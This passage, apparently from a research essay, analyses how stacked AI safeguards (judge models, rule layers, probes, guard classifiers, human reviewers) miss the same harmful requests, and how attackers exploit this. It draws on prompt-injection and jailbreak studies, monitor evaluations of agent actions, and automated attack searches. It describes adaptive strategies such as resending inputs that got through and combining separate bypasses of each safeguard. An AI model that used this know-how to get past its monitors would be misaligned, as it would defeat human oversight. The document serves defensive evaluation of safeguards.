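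In the two-class example, both safeguards failed on at most 25% of requests, even when every request was hard, but that limit assumed that the attacker chose the mix without regard to the two safeguards. An attacker who tests the stack tries hard requests until one gets through, which takes four tries on average, and then resends that one. The attacker's success rate then depends on how the two safeguards treat that one request, not on an average over requests. It can stay below 100% if one safeguard is a judge model that samples its answers, because the judge may block some of the repeats.

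Even a pair whose failures look independent is vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Knight and Leveson's programs 6 and 22, for example, failed together on 15 of a million random cases. Someone who could test both at once would need about 67,000 random cases, on average, to find an input that defeats both, and could then reuse it. Security against an adaptive attacker therefore depends on whether they can find an input that beats both safeguards, and how many attempts that takes.

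### Repeated attempts

If each attempt gets past both safeguards with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table applies this to the two-class example, for a pair whose joint miss rate equals the average. The third row counts only the requests the attacker sends to B after screening on A.

| Requests sent | One request succeeds | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
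|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, if misses were independent | 0.022% | 0.2% | 2.2% | about 13,500 |
| Natural mix | 0.26% | 2.6% | 23% | about 1,150 |
| Requests that got past A | 17% | 85% | over 99.9% | 16 |
| Hard requests only | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | 11 |

At a joint miss rate of 0.26%, someone who sends a hundred natural requests has nearly a one-in-four chance of getting at least one past all the safeguards. With hard requests, ten are enough to make this nearly certain.

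The formula assumes that the attempts are distinct and roughly independent. Resending a request that a fixed classifier has blocked achieves nothing, and light rewording may achieve little more. Littlewood and colleagues' review of software diversity describes an experiment in which Ammann and Knight reran the Knight–Leveson programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Near the top of that range, an attacker learns hardly more from ten variants of one input than from a single attempt.

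Attackers also usually want something in particular, and some goals are much harder to achieve than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from repeated attempts to make several leading models comply with 159 harmful prompts. Each individual prompt followed the formula. For most models, the average success rate over all prompts rose far more slowly, because a small number of prompts had a tiny chance of success per attempt and needed a very large number of attempts. The exception was a small Llama model on which every prompt succeeded within the number of attempts allowed.

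Suppose half of an attacker's goals have a 20% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.2% chance. The average is 10.1%, and putting that average into the formula predicts that 88% of the goals will succeed within 20 attempts. The true figure is 51%, because nearly all the easy goals succeed and nearly all the hard ones fail.

Results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. VentureBeat reported them from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation, which covered a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts a success rate above 99% after 24 attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. With safeguards on, it was 57.1% after 200. Unequal difficulty would explain the shortfall,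 as would similarity among the attempts. Claude Opus 5, a later model, did much better on a different test, in which attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) expected attackers to try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the chance of success per attempt, p, as those ideas run out. They also expected attackers to learn from failures, which raises p. The two effects might roughly cancel, in which case a constant p would be a fair approximation, but they had no data to settle the question. For safeguards too, 1 − (1 − p)^n is therefore a first estimate of the chance of at least one success in n attempts, and it can be too high or too low.

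### Does correlation still matter?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* warns that AI companies' safety techniques may all fail at once. When the online magazine Foom ran an article on the paper, a reader objected that correlation does not matter against an adversary who can cause failures at the same moment that would not normally coincide. The reader was thinking of future, more powerful AI systems as the adversary and allowed that the analysis might help with current ones. The article's author accepted the criticism. Langner (2017) makes a related complaint about industrial safety. Safety analysts used to leave out simultaneous failures of several components because nobody had observed any, yet manipulating several components together is the logical thing for a cyberattacker to do.

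Littlewood and Strigini had answered a broader version of this objection, that security failures are deliberate and so cannot be treated probabilistically. They compare it to an older claim that software failures are "systematic" because a faulty program fails every time the same conditions recur. The program does fail every time, but nobody knows when those conditions will next arise. Similarly, an attacker acts on purpose, but the system's owner does not know what the attacker will try or when an attempt will succeed. The attacker is also uncertain about the system. They treat probability here as a degree of belief, so an event does not have to be repeatable to have a probability.

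This reply justifies using probability, but it does not justify relying on a joint miss rate measured on natural traffic. Littlewood and Strigini themselves say that attackers control the mix of attacks. They think forecasting may work for vandalism by large crowds, which leaves plenty of data, but is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues had earlier said more bluntly that attacks never follow a fixed profile, because attackers give up on exhausted ideas and invent attacks that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start.

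One partial remedy is to measure by category. If C₁, C₂ and so on are types of attack, and P(A|i) and P(B|i) are the two miss rates on type i, Littlewood and Strigini write the joint miss rate as

Σ P(Cᵢ) [P(A|i) P(B|i) + Covᵢ],

where Covᵢ is the covariance of the two difficulty functions within type i, which is zero if difficulty does not vary for one of the safeguards. When attackers change the proportions P(Cᵢ), the defender can put in the new ones and recalculate. In the four-class example, the overall natural rate of 0.078% gives no hint of trouble, while the category rates show at once that a quarter of the requests in the overlap get through. The method stops working when an attacker picks out the weakest inputs within a category or invents a new one, and an attacker who can test the assembled stack can do both.

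The reader is therefore right about correlations measured on natural traffic, but wrong to dismiss coincident failure altogether. The overlap between two safeguards' misses determines how many attempts an attacker needs to beat both, and if there were no overlap, the attacker would never succeed. With natural requests, the attacker in the two-class example needs 67 attempts on average to beat one safeguard and 385 to beat both. If the misses were independent, beating both would take about 4,500. With hard requests, the attacker needs an average of two attempts to beat one safeguard and four to beat both. In each case, adding the second safeguard multiplies the average number of attempts by 1/p, where p is the chance that it misses an input the first one missed, calculated on the inputs the attacker actually uses.

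### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers usually measure how long a system runs before it fails. For deliberate attacks, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which may include money and skill as well as time, and estimating the probability that a system survives a given amount of effort. They argued that time is the wrong measure because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, followed with two experiments on how to measure effort and reward.

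Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, applied the idea to a motor controller with three encrypted channels. The controller follows the majority, so a saboteur must find the keys to two channels. If the saboteur's effort is t, the number of keys tried out of T possible ones, the chance of finding one key is τ = t/T. When the channels use different keys, the best strategy is to work on one channel until its key is found and then move to the next, which finds two keys with probability about τ²/2.

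Different keys therefore help most against an attacker who will accept a small chance of success. For a 2% chance, the attacker needs ten times as many tries as when all channels share one key. A 20% chance takes about three times as many, and certainty only twice as many. Gashi and colleagues conclude that different keys add a lot to protection that is already fairly strong but very little to weak protection.

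The model of Gashi and colleagues assumes that the keys were chosen independently and that finding one does not help with the next. The first assumption is reasonable for keys but not for safeguards built in similar ways. An attacker can also find keys one at a time, whereas a harmful request has to beat both safeguards at once. That difference disappears if the attacker can find one change that defeats A and another that defeats B, and can put both into the same request without either spoiling the other. The efforts then add up instead of multiplying. In the two-class example, two separate searches of 67 attempts each would take 134 attempts rather than 385, and the low joint miss rate on natural traffic would not reveal this weakness. The reader's objection is strongest in this case. This approach depends partly on feedback, because an attacker who learns only that the stack blocked a request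 does not know which safeguard to work on. The strategy in the model likewise requires the attacker to recognize a correct key.

*Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (Popov, 2017) describes a model of a protection system with two different channels, in which successful attacks create new faults. Coordination between attacks also mattered in this model. The system could be more than ten times less reliable when attacks on the two channels were synchronized than when they were independent.

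The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, already measures AI safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. It records how long an expert red teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that this time rose 40-fold for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as from minutes to several hours. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues had asked whether unlimited effort makes a breach certain or whether some systems would never be breached. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

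These times measure only the first success. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the effort needed for the first breach is a poor predictor of the effort needed for the second.

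## How often do safeguards miss together on inputs that nobody optimised against them?

Most of the joint miss rates so far came from invented difficulty values. The most detailed measurement of current AI safeguards without an attacker is Yang's October 2026 study, which is the source of the 13.4% and 10.5% miss rates quoted at the start. Yang tested five safeguards on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a shell command or changing a database. One safeguard is a rule layer, which compares the text of an action with 174 patterns. The other four are judge models: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from Anthropic. The safeguards should block 560 of the actions, and nobody reworded these in response to the verdicts.

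Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would have missed about six of the same actions, or 1.1%. They both missed 29, or 5.2%, so Opus missed about half of the actions Haiku missed. The rule layer missed 75 actions, more than either judge, but Opus also missed only seven of those. Those seven are 1.3% of all actions, close to the 1.4% expected if the rule layer's misses and Opus's were independent.

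### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent safeguards that would produce the same rate. If g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, n independent layers that each miss a share g would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

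For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.052, so n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.32. This means the two judges together are equivalent to about one and a third independent judges.

| Pair | Actions both missed | Expected if independent | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 6.2 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 10.0 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 10.0 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
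| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5 | 1.4 | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.80 | 1.36 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 7.9 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7.9 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 12.7 | 2.13 | 1.06 |

The floor is the value n would take if the worse safeguard also missed everything the better one missed. It is 1 only when the two miss equally often. GPT-5.5 missed eight actions and Sonnet missed 95. If Sonnet had missed all eight, n would be 1.41, so the measured 1.57 is much closer to complete overlap than to independence.

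GPT-5.5 owes its low miss count partly to a scoring choice. It answered "review", which refers the action to a human, for 47 of the 560 actions, and the table counts those as caught. If no human is there to look, they are misses, and GPT-5.5's miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8%. Under this stricter scoring, pairs of judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rule layer with a judge is worth 1.86 to 2.09. The median φ is 0.43 between judges and 0.01 between the rule layer and a judge. All six correlations between judges are statistically significant, and none of the four involving the rule layer is. (Yang notes that an earlier study of a seven-layer stack under an adaptive attacker found correlations of 0.30 to 0.75.)

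Under the stricter scoring, all four judges together missed 19 actions, and adding the rule layer cut that to two. A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it reduced shared misses. When Yang gave the rule layer an extra set of rules for cloud services, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but any three of the judges had already caught every action it newly blocked.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions, but it and GPT-5.5 together were worth only 1.26 layers. The overlap was more stable than the miss rates. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Anthropic models, an older Sonnet missed 21 actions instead of 95, but pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers under the stricter scoring.

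### Why the rule pairs do not prove independence

With only seven or ten joint misses, the measured correlation could easily be near zero even if the safeguards' misses were correlated. Yang therefore required the whole 90% confidence interval for the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2 before declaring two safeguards independent. The odds ratio is the odds that a judge misses an action the rule layer missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rule layer caught, and it equals 1 when the misses are independent.

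None of the four rule pairs met the first standard. The interval for the ratio ran from 0.56 to 2.32 with Haiku, from 0.37 to 1.79 with Opus, from 0.36 to 1.35 with Sonnet, and from 0.31 to 10.02 with GPT-5.5. Three of the pairs had too little data to meet the standard even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. All four met a second standard, φ between −0.30 and 0.30, but Yang discarded it as too easy because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also met it as a pair, despite an odds ratio of 8.5. The data are compatible with independence between the rule layer and a judge, and also with moderate dependence in either direction.

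### Three corpora with different hard inputs

The 1,119 actions come from three corpora. The developers of the rule layer tuned it on the internal corpus. The same team wrote the independent corpus later, but added rules when an action exposed a gap. The held-out corpus covers areas they did not write the rules for, such as cloud accounts and databases.

| | Internal | Independent | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
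| Actions to block | 129 | 344 | 87 |
| Rule layer's miss rate | 6.2% | 6.1% | 52.9% |
| Median φ between two judges | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Median φ between rule layer and judge | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The detailed figures do not support the apparent rise in correlation between the judges as inputs get harder. The held-out corpus was hard for the rule layer but easy for the judges. Yang's numbers imply that each judge missed between one and four of the 87 actions, and that only one action was missed by more than one judge, with all four missing it. The median of 0.53 therefore rests on a single action and is very weak evidence.

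The internal median is misleading too. On that corpus, the three pairs of Anthropic judges had correlations of 0.50 to 0.67, while the three pairs with GPT-5.5 were all at −0.03. The median of 0.23 is the midpoint between the two groups. For the Anthropic pairs alone, the medians are 0.60, 0.48 and 0.49, so they don't rise.

The rule layer's near-independence may also be partly a product of how many actions each corpus contributed. The theory predicts this dependence on Q. Of the rule layer's 75 misses, 46 were in the held-out corpus, where the judges missed almost nothing. On the independent corpus alone, the rule layer and Opus missed six of the same actions, when about three would be expected if their misses were independent. When Yang compared actions only within the same corpus, the odds ratios for the four pairs that include the rule layer were between 1.7 and 4.0, higher than in the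 combined data, though none differed significantly from 1.

Safeguards also missed together more often than independence predicts in a test on another team's corpus. Yang ran the rule layer and three Anthropic judges on 558 risky shell commands from RedCode-Exec. The rule layer missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. These numbers are high partly because Yang treated every command as one to block and counted a warning as a miss. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rule layer paired with each judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's three corpora. For the judge with the fewest misses, this means that it and the rule layer both missed roughly 300 commands, compared with 260 under independence and 336 under complete overlap. Pairs of judges overlapped more, scoring 0.11 to 0.19.

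After Yang grouped the commands by difficulty, two of the three rule pairs no longer showed a detectable association. A pattern matcher and a language model work very differently, but the same kinds of commands can evidently be hard for both.

### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty?

Yang also tried to estimate how much of the overlap between judges is due to some actions being harder than others. For each pair, Yang scored every action by the share of the other safeguards that missed it. Actions with the same score should be roughly equally difficult, so any joint misses among them beyond the number expected if the two missed independently would need another explanation.

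The share of excess joint misses that difficulty explains depends heavily on which safeguards are used to score difficulty. When the other two judges scored it, the share was 53.9%, or 61.8% under the stricter scoring of "review". When Yang added the rule layer to the scorers, the shares dropped to 31.8% and 48.1%, although the pairs and their misses were the same. Yang's explanation is that the rule layer's misses carry little information about which actions are hard for a judge, so including them makes the score noisier.

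Choosing better scorers would not settle the matter. Two judges can produce only three scores (neither, one or both missed), so actions of quite different difficulty end up in the same group. The method attributes the resulting overlap to something other than difficulty, which makes difficulty's share too low. If all the judges have the same blind spot because their training was similar, the scorers will miss those actions too, and the method will overstate the share by counting the blind spot as difficulty. The data don't show how large either error is.

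Yang checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, tend to fool two judges at once. Disguised commands did so less often than other commands, but this comparison rests on at most three joint misses.

### Shared errors across language models

Studies of language models outside safety work suggest that the overlap between Yang's judges is not unusual. The closest parallel is *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models were wrong 28% to 36% of the time, and the mean φ between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

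Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the mean correlation:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

This count describes a panel that votes, whereas Yang's layer count describes a stack that fails only when every member does. If the mean correlation φ stays the same, adding judges cannot raise the count above 1/φ, here about 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the count to 1.9, and asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, from 2.2 to 1.9. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops. It reports a mean correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, which leaves about 2.6 effective votes.

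Difficulty explained far less in Kohli's data than in Yang's. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and it accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would achieve, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two studies explain different quantities. Also, the items that people disagree on are not necessarily the ones that are hard for language models. Yang's measure, based on the misses of other models, is closer to θ(x), but it also counts blind spots that models share as difficulty.

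Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 349 models that had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 that had answered 14,042 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, showed the same pattern.

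These percentages measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong, not how often both were wrong. Two safeguards that both miss a harmful request have automatically given the same wrong answer, so this measure can't show how often they miss together. Kim and colleagues' result is better evidence that models share mistaken beliefs than that they fail on the same inputs.

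In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, pairing each model only with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty seems unlikely to explain the trend.

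Goel and colleagues also had nine judge models grade the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Counting joint misses between judges would not reveal this bias. If it extends to agent actions, a judge may be especially likely to approve a bad action proposed by a model that resembles it.

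### Tests on real traffic

People or language models wrote the test cases in Yang's corpora, so they are not a sample of what deployed agents do. Half of the cases are harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary use. The joint miss rate of 5.2% therefore applies to Yang's mix of actions, and the rate in natural traffic could be higher or lower.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger experiment with planted commands, which compared a classifier with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers, working with a coding agent, received one clearly dangerous command to approve or reject. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, and Anthropic's classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so both missed 110, or 10.4%, compared with the 9.5% expected if their misses were independent.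 The two rates are close mainly because the testers missed 86% of all the commands. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught but only 5% of those it missed, so human review added even less behind the classifier than the testers' overall catch rate of 14% suggests.

Several studies have run safeguards on real conversations, but none reports a joint miss rate. The nearest is *WildChat* (2024), a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations. One toxicity classifier flagged 8.12% of user messages, another flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%, but nobody checked the messages that neither flagged. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many toxic messages both classifiers missed from the overlap in what they caught. If every flag were correct and the classifiers were independent, 8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73 ≈ 13.2% of messages would be toxic,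 and both classifiers would have missed about a fifth of those. But this estimate assumes independence, which is the point in question. *ShareChat* (2025) ran the same classifiers on conversations from five chatbot platforms and has the same limitation.

Human labels would solve this problem. *ToxicChat* (2023) has them for 10,166 examples from real conversations with a chatbot, but it reports results for each moderation tool separately. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten moderation systems, and three general language models for comparison, on 68 publicly documented failures of AI applications. It also reports each system's results separately.

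When two safeguards are weak, their separate results can still set a high minimum for how often both miss. OpenAI's moderation tool caught eight of the 68 failures in RealHarm and Google's Perspective caught seven. Together they caught at most 15, so both missed at least 53. When the safeguards are strong, we can learn very little from separate results about how often their misses coincide. GPT-4o missed seven failures and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed eight, so both could have missed anywhere from zero to seven. RealHarm also includes only failures that became public, so its 68 cases are a selected sample.

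The same difficulty affects the most relevant data from deployed agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of a two-stage classifier on actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic knew about these actions only because an employee had refused them at the time or someone had flagged them afterwards. The 52 would therefore not include a harmful action that the employee, the classifier and every later check all missed, which is the kind of coincident failure that matters most.

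## How often do safeguards fail together when an attacker chooses the inputs?

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test so far of stacked safeguards under attack. They put seven safeguards around a language model and used an automated search to find prompts that would get harmful answers out of it. They measured coincident failure in three ways: whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the search targets each one separately, whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, and how often the search gets past a whole stack running together.

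The correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 that Yang quotes come from an earlier version of this paper. In that version, searches against different safeguards could share a stream of random numbers, so two safeguards that blocked nothing could receive the same attack and appear to fail together. All the figures below come from the current version, which gives every search its own stream.

### Seven safeguards around one model

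Alotaibi and colleagues mainly targeted Vicuna-7B, an older chat model with weak safety training and publicly downloadable parameters. They took 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. They call these "behaviors" because the search rewords a request many times while aiming for the same harmful result. The search received feedback on whether a safeguard had blocked an attempt and how close the model came to complying. They ran it three times from different random starting points.

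Two of the safeguards are filters that look for unusual text. One blocks prompts that a language model rates as improbable, and the other applies a simple statistic to the tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Two more are probes, small classifiers that read the target model's internal activity at an early and a middle layer. A refusal-priming prompt adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse. A perturbation aggregator makes several slightly altered copies of a prompt, gets a reply to each, checks whether most replies comply or refuse, and returns one from the majority. The last safeguard is a guard classifier, a separate language model trained to recognize harmful requests.

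A miss, as defined at the start, requires only that the safeguard lets the prompt through, but an attack succeeds only if Vicuna then also gives a harmful answer. The success rates in the table therefore also reflect Vicuna's own refusals, which is why the attack succeeds on only 74% of behaviors even when there is no safeguard.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
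|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the guard classifier greatly reduced the first attack's success rate. The aggregator reduced it slightly, and the other five safeguards left it within the margin of error for the bare model.

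An automated grader judged each answer five times, and the majority judgment determined whether the answer counted as harmful. One author also checked 618 answers, mostly ones for which the grader gave inconsistent judgments or none, and labeled more of them harmful than the grader had. Using the human labels raises the success rates by up to six percentage points but does not change the conclusion about pairs of safeguards.

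### Attacking each safeguard separately

For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and colleagues compared the behaviors on which the search succeeded behind one with those on which it succeeded behind the other. For the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard classifier, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65. Repeated runs of the same attack against Vicuna with no safeguard agreed just as well, with an average φ of 0.62, so the values for the pairs are not by themselves strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

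If each run succeeds on 74% of behaviors, a φ of 0.62 means that two runs both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67,

or 67% of behaviors, compared with 55% if the runs were independent. Some behaviors are easy to get out of Vicuna and others are hard, so any two attacks tend to succeed on the same ones.

Five of the fifteen pairs had a φ above the control value of 0.62, and the other ten were below it. The largest excess was 0.026, much smaller than the uncertainty in the control, where the three comparisons between unprotected runs gave 0.56, 0.64 and 0.66. No pair of safeguards therefore failed together detectably more often than two unprotected runs did. The safeguards' failures are still far from independent, but this experiment doesn't show that the dependence comes from anything the safeguards have in common.

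Alotaibi and colleagues estimated the effect of behavior difficulty in two ways. They first held constant each behavior's success rate against the bare model, which cut the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. They also fitted a statistical model in which each behavior has one level of difficulty across all safeguards. In that model, difficulty alone would produce a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. The first method probably understates the effect of difficulty because it measures difficulty coarsely. With three runs per behavior, the success rate against the bare model can take only four values. Yang's difficulty scores are also coarse.

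"Difficulty" here mostly reflects how hard it is to get Vicuna to comply, whereas θ(x) in the earlier sections is the chance that a safeguard misses an input. A behavior can therefore be easy for the attacker even if a good classifier would recognize it at once.

The six pairs that include the guard classifier had much lower correlations, from 0.01 to 0.11. This is poor evidence that the guard makes up for the other safeguards' weaknesses. The guard's failure rate was 3% and the likelihood filter's was 72%. With rates that far apart, φ cannot exceed about 0.11, even if the filter fails every time the guard does. The measured value for that pair was 0.11, so the overlap was about as large as it could be.

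### Giving every safeguard the same prompts

In a deployed stack, every safeguard receives the same prompt. To reproduce this, Alotaibi and colleagues collected the 800 final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model, and tested every safeguard on all of them. They did this for only one of the three runs.

The correlation between pairs of safeguards now ranged from 0.02 to 1.00. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had the correlation of 1.00. Both missed all 800 prompts, so their joint miss rate was 100%, and the correlation between their misses is undefined because neither safeguard's results vary. The reported φ of 1.00 instead compares the harmfulness of Vicuna's answers behind the filter with the harmfulness of the same answers behind the probe.

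The token filter blocked seven of the 800 prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30, so these two also blocked almost nothing. The guard classifier blocked 786. The likelihood filter missed all 14 prompts that the guard missed, so their joint miss rate was 1.75%, the same as the guard's alone.

Alotaibi and colleagues conclude that anyone measuring safeguards on shared prompts should also record how the model responds without any safeguards. For 18 of the 21 pairs, they could predict φ to within 0.04 without comparing the two safeguards, by taking the lower of each safeguard's correlation with the bare model. In the other three pairs, both safeguards change how the model answers, and the measured φ was lower than predicted by at most 0.055.

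Among the 800 prompts, leaving out the guard classifier, attacks succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were optimized for and 69.5% of the time against the rest. Most of the safeguards in this experiment did so little that the search had almost nothing specific to adapt to, so the similar rates are weaker evidence that attacks transfer between defenses than researchers would usually take them to be.

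### Attacking the assembled stack

A company that has tested its safeguards only one at a time might estimate the strength of the full stack by counting the behaviors that succeeded against every individual safeguard. Alotaibi and colleagues compared this estimate with the results of direct attacks on six stacks.

| Stack | Best safeguard alone | Estimate from separate tests | Measured on the stack |
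|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| All except the guard classifier | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token filter and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

In all five stacks without the guard classifier, the attack succeeded more often than separate tests had indicated, and each difference was statistically significant. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack did better than its strongest member by about seven percentage points, less than half the improvement expected from the separate tests.

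Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to safeguards that interact when they run together, but chance in the search could explain much of it. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna both succeed on about 67% of behaviors, seven percentage points below the 74% for a single run. The likelihood filter and the token filter blocked almost nothing, so testing them separately amounts to attacking unprotected Vicuna twice, and the estimate for that pair was also about seven points too low. The effect is larger with six tests. If difficulty varies as much as in the fitted model, six separate runs against unprotected Vicuna would all succeed on only about half of the behaviors. An estimate from separate tests counts a behavior only if the search succeeded in every test, while an attacker facing the assembled stack has to succeed only once. Separate tests therefore make a stack look safer than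 it is, even if its safeguards do not interact.

Multiplying the separate success rates gives a still lower figure. For the six safeguards other than the guard, the product is

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.72 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14,

so the measured 57% is about four times the independence prediction. But this comparison does not show that the safeguards share blind spots, because each of the six rates already includes Vicuna's own refusals, and the product counts those six times. Six safeguards that did nothing at all would each have a rate of 74%, and multiplying those rates would predict 16%.

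A fairer calculation counts Vicuna's 0.74 only once. Dividing each rate by 0.74 isolates the safeguard's effect, and multiplying the results together and then by 0.74 gives about 64%. This is slightly above the measured 57%, but the separate rates are too uncertain for the difference to mean much. The stack is weak mainly because its safeguards hardly stop this attack, and correlation between them adds little.

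Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show that a model's own refusals can easily be mistaken for a safeguard's. They counted refusals by the guard separately from refusals by the model behind it. In one test that presented harmful requests as images, a system with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100, and a system whose guard could also read images refused all 100. The text-only guard blocked nothing, so all 91 refusals in its system came from the model. In the other system, the guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals.

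### The refusals that stacking adds

Stacking safeguards also blocks more harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8 of the benchmark's 100 harmless requests. When Alotaibi and colleagues tested the seven safeguards separately, at least one caused a refusal for 60 of the requests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had blocked.

This is clearer evidence of interaction than the attack results, since it involves no search and was the same in all three runs. The priming prompt and the aggregator both change what Vicuna generates. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone, and the probes then measure the internal activity of a model whose behavior has already changed.

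The safeguards also tended to refuse the same harmless requests. If they refused independently, at least one of them would refuse 81% of harmless requests, or 68% after counting Vicuna's own refusals only once. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one refused 60%. This overlap reduces the share of harmless requests refused, but interactions in the assembled stack more than canceled that advantage.

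Against the first attack, the guard classifier alone held the success rate to 3% while refusing 26% of harmless requests. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the success rate to 2%, a difference well within chance, but raised refusals of harmless requests to 83%. The seven safeguards together also refused 398 of 400 requests from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

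### A second attack and a second model

In the second attack, another language model rewrote its prompts based on the target's replies. It typically tried 24 candidates per behavior, compared with 720 for the first attack. As expected from the smaller budget, it was less successful against Vicuna without safeguards and against six of the seven safeguards.

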